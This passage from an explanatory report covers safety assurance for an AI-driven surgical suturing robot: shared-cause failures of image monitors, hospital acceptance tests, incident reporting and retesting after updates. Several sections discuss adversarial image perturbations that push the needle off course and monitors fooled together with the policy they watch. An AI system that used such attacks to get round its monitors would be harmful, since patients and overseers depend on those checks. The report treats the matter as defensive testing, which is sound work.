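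or about 1 in 1,850, roughly eleven times the first estimate. More than 90% of the injuries would happen in smoke. Using each safeguard's average miss rate over all conditions, 14% and 18%, wouldn't solve the problem. Their product gives about 1 in 4,000, less than half the true rate.

A monitor that uses the same image as the policy is especially likely to fail when the policy does. Huang and colleagues used the same fixed image network for the policy and the monitor, so an attack that distorts the network's features could affect both. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a household robot whose safety filter also takes the same camera images as the policy. Running the monitor on a second computer would protect it from a crash of the policy's computer, but not from a misleading image.

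A company can look for such shared causes before it claims independence:

| Shared cause | Safeguards it may weaken together |
|---|---|
| Smoke or blood on the lens | Image monitor, surgeon, and any protected zone located by the camera |
| Altered video sent to both console and policy | Image monitor and surgeon |
| Slack in the instrument cables | Position limits and any stop that relies on joint readings |
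| Failure of a shared computer | Every safeguard running on it |

A separate force sensor or a mechanical stop shares fewer of these causes, though the stop still has to be in the right place. For the suturing robot, I would therefore give more credit to a tested depth stop with its own sensor than to a second image network, even if the network has a better detection rate.

Finally, the company should test the safeguards together on errors the policy actually makes, including those in the worst smoke and under the strongest attacks. If the safeguards stop all of 29 independent dangerous motions in time, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10 such motions get through. That bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test, so making the same claim about smoke alone would require stopping all of 29 independent dangerous motions in smoke.

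## Accepting the system in a hospital and controlling later changes

Once a regulator has authorised the suturing robot, each hospital must still decide whether to use it. The regulator judges whether the robot is acceptably safe for its intended use, mostly from tests at other sites. The policy may err more or less often in a particular hospital. A hospital that sees many patients with scarring from earlier operations may find that few of them fall within the operating limits. If its surgeons already close bowel with very few leaks, the robot may offer little benefit even when it works.

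The FDA may also have less capacity to examine such devices than it had two years ago. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a Reuters investigation, reports that a unit central to assessing medical AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025. Two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson replied that the agency applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other product.

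### Responsibility inside the hospital

England has two clinical safety standards for health IT, which the NHS updated in 2018 to include medical devices. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys the system, in this case the hospital. Under NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, each has to do its own risk assessment. A clinical safety officer is responsible for the process. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's work may include hazard workshops, a hazard log and a clinical safety case report. For the suturing robot, the log might include local hazards that the manufacturer couldn't know about, such as staff regularly swapping endoscopes between carts.

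NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that health bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards. The adopters' guide describes them less precisely, as legally required. Since a change in the law in July 2025, future versions could require compliance. The review also acknowledges that the standards don't adequately address AI, and its focus groups wanted stronger monitoring after deployment. NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management* gave 11 September 2026 as the closing date for comments. Until the revision appears, an English hospital could satisfy DCB0160 without a good plan for detecting when a policy becomes less reliable.

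American guidance is newer and voluntary. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published joint guidance that includes quality monitoring and voluntary safety reporting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*. A certification scheme followed in 2026. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the scheme covers a hospital's governance, training and monitoring but does not validate individual AI products. Certification therefore does not show that a surgical robot performs well under a particular hospital's lamps.

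### Documents and connections to check before buying

The 2025 guidance is most useful for the questions it gives hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that hospitals should ask how a vendor validated its product, whether the vendor can validate it locally and how the vendor evaluated relevant biases. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, also recommends requesting model cards, which briefly describe a model's training, uses and performance.

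For a robot that moves a needle, a hospital would need more detail than a model card usually contains. It could ask for:

- The full operating limits, with the test results that led the company to set them.
- Trial reports that state the number of animals and patients, the software version and every occasion on which a surgeon took over.
- Robustness reports that state which disturbances and attacks the testers used, how strong they were, whether the testers had the policy's weights, and which failures remain.
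- A list of software components, including the version of the weights and any foundation model underneath. Security staff need this to find out whether a newly published vulnerability affects the robot.
- Known failures, including incidents at other hospitals and errors that the company accepted as residual risk.

The company may understandably not want to share working attacks, but it could let the hospital's security staff read the report under a confidentiality agreement without giving them the altered images.

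The contract should also set out who does what after installation, so that this is clear before anyone is injured. Guzman and colleagues warn that when one company makes the device and another develops the software, it can be unclear who is responsible for performance, safety monitoring and incident reports.

Security staff should then trace the video from the camera to the policy's computer in the actual operating room, because a recording device may have been connected between them even if the manufacturer tested the design as one locked cart. They should also try to reach the robot from an ordinary hospital computer, and disconnect the network while the robot sutures a phantom to see whether it continues or stops safely.

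Surgical robots need a stricter rule for remote maintenance than most hospital equipment does. The connection could stay off until a staff member turns it on for a stated job, and a physical switch could keep it off during operations. The hospital should log each session and refuse any arrangement that lets the company install new weights without notice.

### Trying the robot with local cameras and lighting

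A hospital can't repeat the manufacturer's trials, but it can check whether the installation has a serious problem. Suppose the robot completed 95% of stitches in the manufacturer's phantom tests. The hospital runs 20 stitches on the same kind of phantom with its own endoscope, lamp and image settings, and requires at least 17 successes and no dangerous motion. A robot that still succeeds 95% of the time has a 98% chance of reaching 17 successes. If an unfamiliar camera has cut the success rate to 60%, that chance is less than 2%.

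This is a coarse check, since a robot whose success rate has fallen to 85% would still reach 17 successes about two-thirds of the time. The hospital could add stitches at the edges of the operating limits, for instance with the endoscope 10 cm from the cut. It should also repeat the test every few months to catch the effects of wear and replacement cameras.

The next step could be shadow deployment, in which the surgeon sews as usual while the software records the policy's proposed motions. The scene at the start of each stitch is the same for both, so the hospital can compare where the surgeon and the policy would put the needle. When the two placements differ, another surgeon could judge them without knowing which was the policy's. The hospital would also learn how often the image checks raise false alarms on its own patients.

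Thirty operations with ten stitches each would give 300 such comparisons, although from only 30 patients. As with any shadow run, good agreement doesn't show that the policy would finish the stitch safely. Frequent disagreement, or alarms in half the operations, would be a good reason to return the robot.

Before the hospital uses the robot on a patient, the whole team should rehearse failures on a phantom. In one drill, the trainer stops the robot with the needle halfway through the tissue, and the surgeon has to regain control and remove the needle. In another, the robot loses power, and someone times the team as the assistant frees the instruments and the nurse prepares for conventional surgery. The drills also check whether this hospital keeps the right instruments in the room, which the manufacturer's tests can't show, although they may have shown that a surgeon can work the override.

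### Credentialing the surgeon and the team

Credentialing is how a hospital checks that a clinician is qualified for a particular kind of work. The FDA leaves surgeons' training on robots to manufacturers, physicians and hospitals, and does not accredit it, but advises hospitals to ensure that surgeons have appropriate credentials. Because robot models work differently, it also wants users trained on each one. The same reasoning supports having the hospital approve a surgeon separately to use an automatic function, even on a robot the surgeon has used for years.

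There is no settled standard for this. The topics of a July session described in the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026) included a paper on "vendor neutral" credentialing. Such credentialing would make hospitals less dependent on each manufacturer's own course. That seems sensible for supervision, since a company has little incentive to fail its customers' surgeons.

A hospital could require each surgeon to supervise the policy in a phantom exercise that includes occasional errors without warning, some as subtle as a needle 2 mm too deep. The surgeon would then do the first few operations with an experienced colleague watching. The surgeon's approval could lapse after some months without use, or when an update changes how the robot moves.

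Surgeons also have to keep their own suturing skills. A surgeon who leaves every routine stitch to the robot will suture by hand only when the tissue is difficult or something has gone wrong, and will have had less recent practice. The hospital could require each surgeon to do a minimum number of manual closures each year.

### What the first 200 operations can prove

If the hospital completes 200 operations without a serious injury, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the shortcut used for earlier trials. That is five times the rate of bile duct injury in gallbladder surgery. A robot that caused such injuries in 0.6% of operations, twice the usual rate, would have a 30% chance of completing 200 operations without one.

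An update weakens the evidence further. If the company replaces the weights after the 120th operation, only the 80 later operations count fully towards the current version, and they are compatible with an injury rate of up to about 3.7%. Ten hospitals with 200 uneventful operations each could together rule out a rate above about 0.15%, provided they used the same version on similar patients and reported every injury. The FDA encourages registries for surgical robots, and a learned policy is a particularly good candidate for one.

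Serious injuries are too rare in a single hospital to serve as the main warning. Guzman and colleagues want performance thresholds set in advance, a standard way to classify incidents, and clear steps to follow when performance crosses a threshold. They also ask for "continuous" monitoring, though co-author Daniel Hashimoto, in a comment on a draft, asks whether they mean constant monitoring or regular checks. A robot could reasonably have both, with software recording alarms, forces and needle depth in every stitch, and a surgeon and an engineer reviewing a sample each month.

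The hospital should stop using the system at once after some events, such as a needle entering the back wall or a depth limit failing to act. For more common events, it needs a threshold. If surgeons took over in 5% of operations during the trial, the hospital could pause use after 5 takeovers in its first 40 operations. If the takeover rate were still 5%, it would pause unnecessarily about 5% of the time. If the rate had tripled to 15%, it would pause about 74% of the time.

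Surgeons may take over less often because they have stopped watching closely, so the monthly sample should include stitches in which nobody intervened.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

American hospitals must report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer if a device may have caused or contributed to it. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, which has to inform the FDA. They don't have to report a malfunction that injured nobody, although staff can. The FDA might therefore never learn of a near miss with the suturing robot unless the manufacturer hears of it or a staff member reports it.

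The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. The number of reports in a given period can be written as

$$R = N \times \lambda \times s \times k$$

where $N$ is the number of operations, $\lambda$ the number of incidents per operation, $s$ the share of incidents that anyone reports and $k$ the average number of reports per reported incident. A hospital wants to know $\lambda$, but the database supplies only $R$. Several people may report one incident while nobody reports another, and no one has to submit the number of operations.

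In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus surgery. According to Tuoi Tre News, the FDA had received eight reports about the system in the roughly three years before the change, including one of an injury. By late 2025 it had received at least 100 more, and at least ten people had reportedly been injured. In most of these injuries, the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. The reported injuries include a leak of fluid from around the brain, a punctured skull base and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

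Both stroke patients are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims that the company aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and Acclarent denies them. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong, and that "there is no credible evidence to show any causal connection" with the injuries.

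Reports per year rose about ninefold. If the number of operations also rose ninefold, the rate per operation might not have changed. Publicity or a change in reporting habits could also have increased the number of reports. Acclarent described the machine learning as identifying anatomy and finding a path between two points the doctor chose, while most of the alleged errors concern the position of the instruments. The new software could have affected both, but the reports don't establish that. The company's reply doesn't show that the AI was safe, either. A rise this large deserves an investigation that uses the device logs and the number of operations.

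Manufacturers often dispute what a report means. Medtronic examined 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms, and concluded that the monitors had missed only one. The company declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each incident, so outsiders can't easily check that conclusion.

A hospital can avoid some of this uncertainty by keeping its own records. For every stitch, the robot should save the images in the form the network received them, the joint readings, the commands, any alarms and the software version. After an injury, investigators could feed the same images to the same weights and see whether the policy produces the same motion. The contract should give the hospital access to these records even during a dispute with the company.

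A hospital should know about any consulting fees a surgeon has received from a manufacturer before it relies on that surgeon's recommendation of the company's equipment. In the TruDi reporting, the surgeon in both stroke cases had received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. Such payments are legal and don't show that anyone acted wrongly.

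### Changes authorised in advance

A company will want to retrain its policy as it collects more demonstrations. A change that could significantly affect safety normally requires a new submission. With a predetermined change control plan, the company instead describes the change beforehand, and the FDA authorises the plan along with the device.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for a plan with three parts, and the current 2025 edition keeps them. The first part lists the planned changes and states how often the company will make them, whether software makes them automatically, and whether every device gets the same version. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and installing the update, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

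A plan may cover retraining on new data of the same type and range, such as more images from the same kind of camera. It may also cover new makes or models of camera, or improvements in performance for a subgroup of the patients already included. The changes must be few, specific and testable, and stay within the device's intended use. The 2024 text gives six example devices, including software for ventilator settings, but none of them moves a surgical instrument.

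Retraining a motion policy could fit these rules if the plan were narrow. For the suturing robot, the company might propose up to two updates a year, using new demonstrations on healthy bowel with the same instruments, camera and network design. It would release an update only after, say, 299 independent phantom stitches without a dangerous motion, a fixed number of stitches in live animals and a new search for attacks. The depth limit would not change. Extending the function to swollen bowel would probably need a new submission, because it changes which patients the robot is for.

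An average score would be a poor acceptance criterion because it can hide new failures. Suppose the old policy fails in 50 of 1,000 simulated scenes and the new one fails in 30. Twenty of those 30 might be scenes that the old policy handled well, perhaps including scenes with thin bowel walls, where surgeons had learned to trust it. The company should compare the versions scene by scene and examine each new failure.

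The FDA will consider plans in which software updates itself or adapts differently at each site, but it recognises that automatic updates add complexity. The difficulty seems severe for surgery, because if every hospital's robot learned from local operations, each would have its own weights, and 200 safe operations at one hospital would provide little evidence about the robot at another.

Guzman and colleagues support change plans because slow reviews could delay improvements that patients need. This is a fair point when the company has found a dangerous weakness and has a better policy ready. The drawback is that the FDA authorises the method but doesn't check the results before each release, and the company keeps those records itself. The company can't loosen the criteria to release an update that fails them, because departing from the plan would generally make the device illegal to sell.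 But the hospitals that install an update may be the first outsiders to see how it behaves.

Hospitals should therefore treat an update as a new acceptance decision. The FDA recommends that labelling describe the changes already made, the data behind them and the device's current performance. In England, NHS Digital's *Guidance on Clinical Safety requirements* applies DCB0160 to a "new or modified" system, so the standard also covers changes to a system already in use. A hospital with several robots could update one first, repeat the 20 phantom stitches and keep the old version on the others until it is satisfied with the new one.

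### What to test again after a change

The required tests depend on what has changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Closed-loop trials, natural disturbances, a new attack search, alarm thresholds and detection, supervision if the errors look different | Arm accuracy, sterilisation, video authentication, a depth limit with its own sensor |
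| New camera or lamp | Closed-loop trials, smoke and lighting ranges, attacks, alarms, delay, authentication if the camera unit is new | Arm accuracy, force limits that don't use the image |
| New instrument | Closed-loop trials, slack and wear, force, depth limit, protected zones, attacks and alarms in scenes with the new instrument | Video authentication, network security |
| New foundation model | Everything listed for new weights, plus timing, response to instructions, origin of the training data and attacks prepared on the public model | Only tests that don't involve the policy |

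A new camera can be a large change for a surgical robot, even though it may qualify for a change plan. Surgical policies have failed much more often after researchers just moved the existing camera.

A new foundation model is the hardest change to control. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the model's developer, rather than the device manufacturer, may initiate a change. A surgical robot company should therefore keep a fixed copy of the model and never run the policy on a service that someone else can update. The company would also struggle to describe a future model specifically enough for a change plan, so adopting one seems likely to require a new submission, even if the model's developer has given the FDA a master file.

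Robustness results need special care because they belong to one set of weights. Let $d_\theta(\delta)$ be the distance by which an image change $\delta$ moves the needle off its path when the network has weights $\theta$. The worst case within the perturbation budget is

$$D(\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} d_\theta(\delta)$$

The testers search for the change $\delta^*$ that comes closest to this maximum. After retraining, the weights are $\theta'$. Running the old attack on the new network gives

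$$d_{\theta'}(\delta^*) \le D(\theta')$$

If the old attack now moves the needle by only 0.5 mm, the worst case for the new network is at least 0.5 mm, but it could be 6 mm under a different image change that nobody has looked for. Ordinary training keeps the policy's output close to the demonstrations on recorded images, but does not limit its output on images altered by an attacker. Two versions with the same success rate on unaltered images can therefore have quite different weaknesses.

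Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much a surgical policy's robustness varies from one retraining to the next. Some weaknesses probably persist through retraining, since the photometric attack prepared on ACT also disrupted π0. It makes sense to run the old attacks first, because they take little effort and a single failure is enough to show that the new version is vulnerable. If the new version passes, the company still has to repeat the full search for attacks on the new weights, with the same effort as before.
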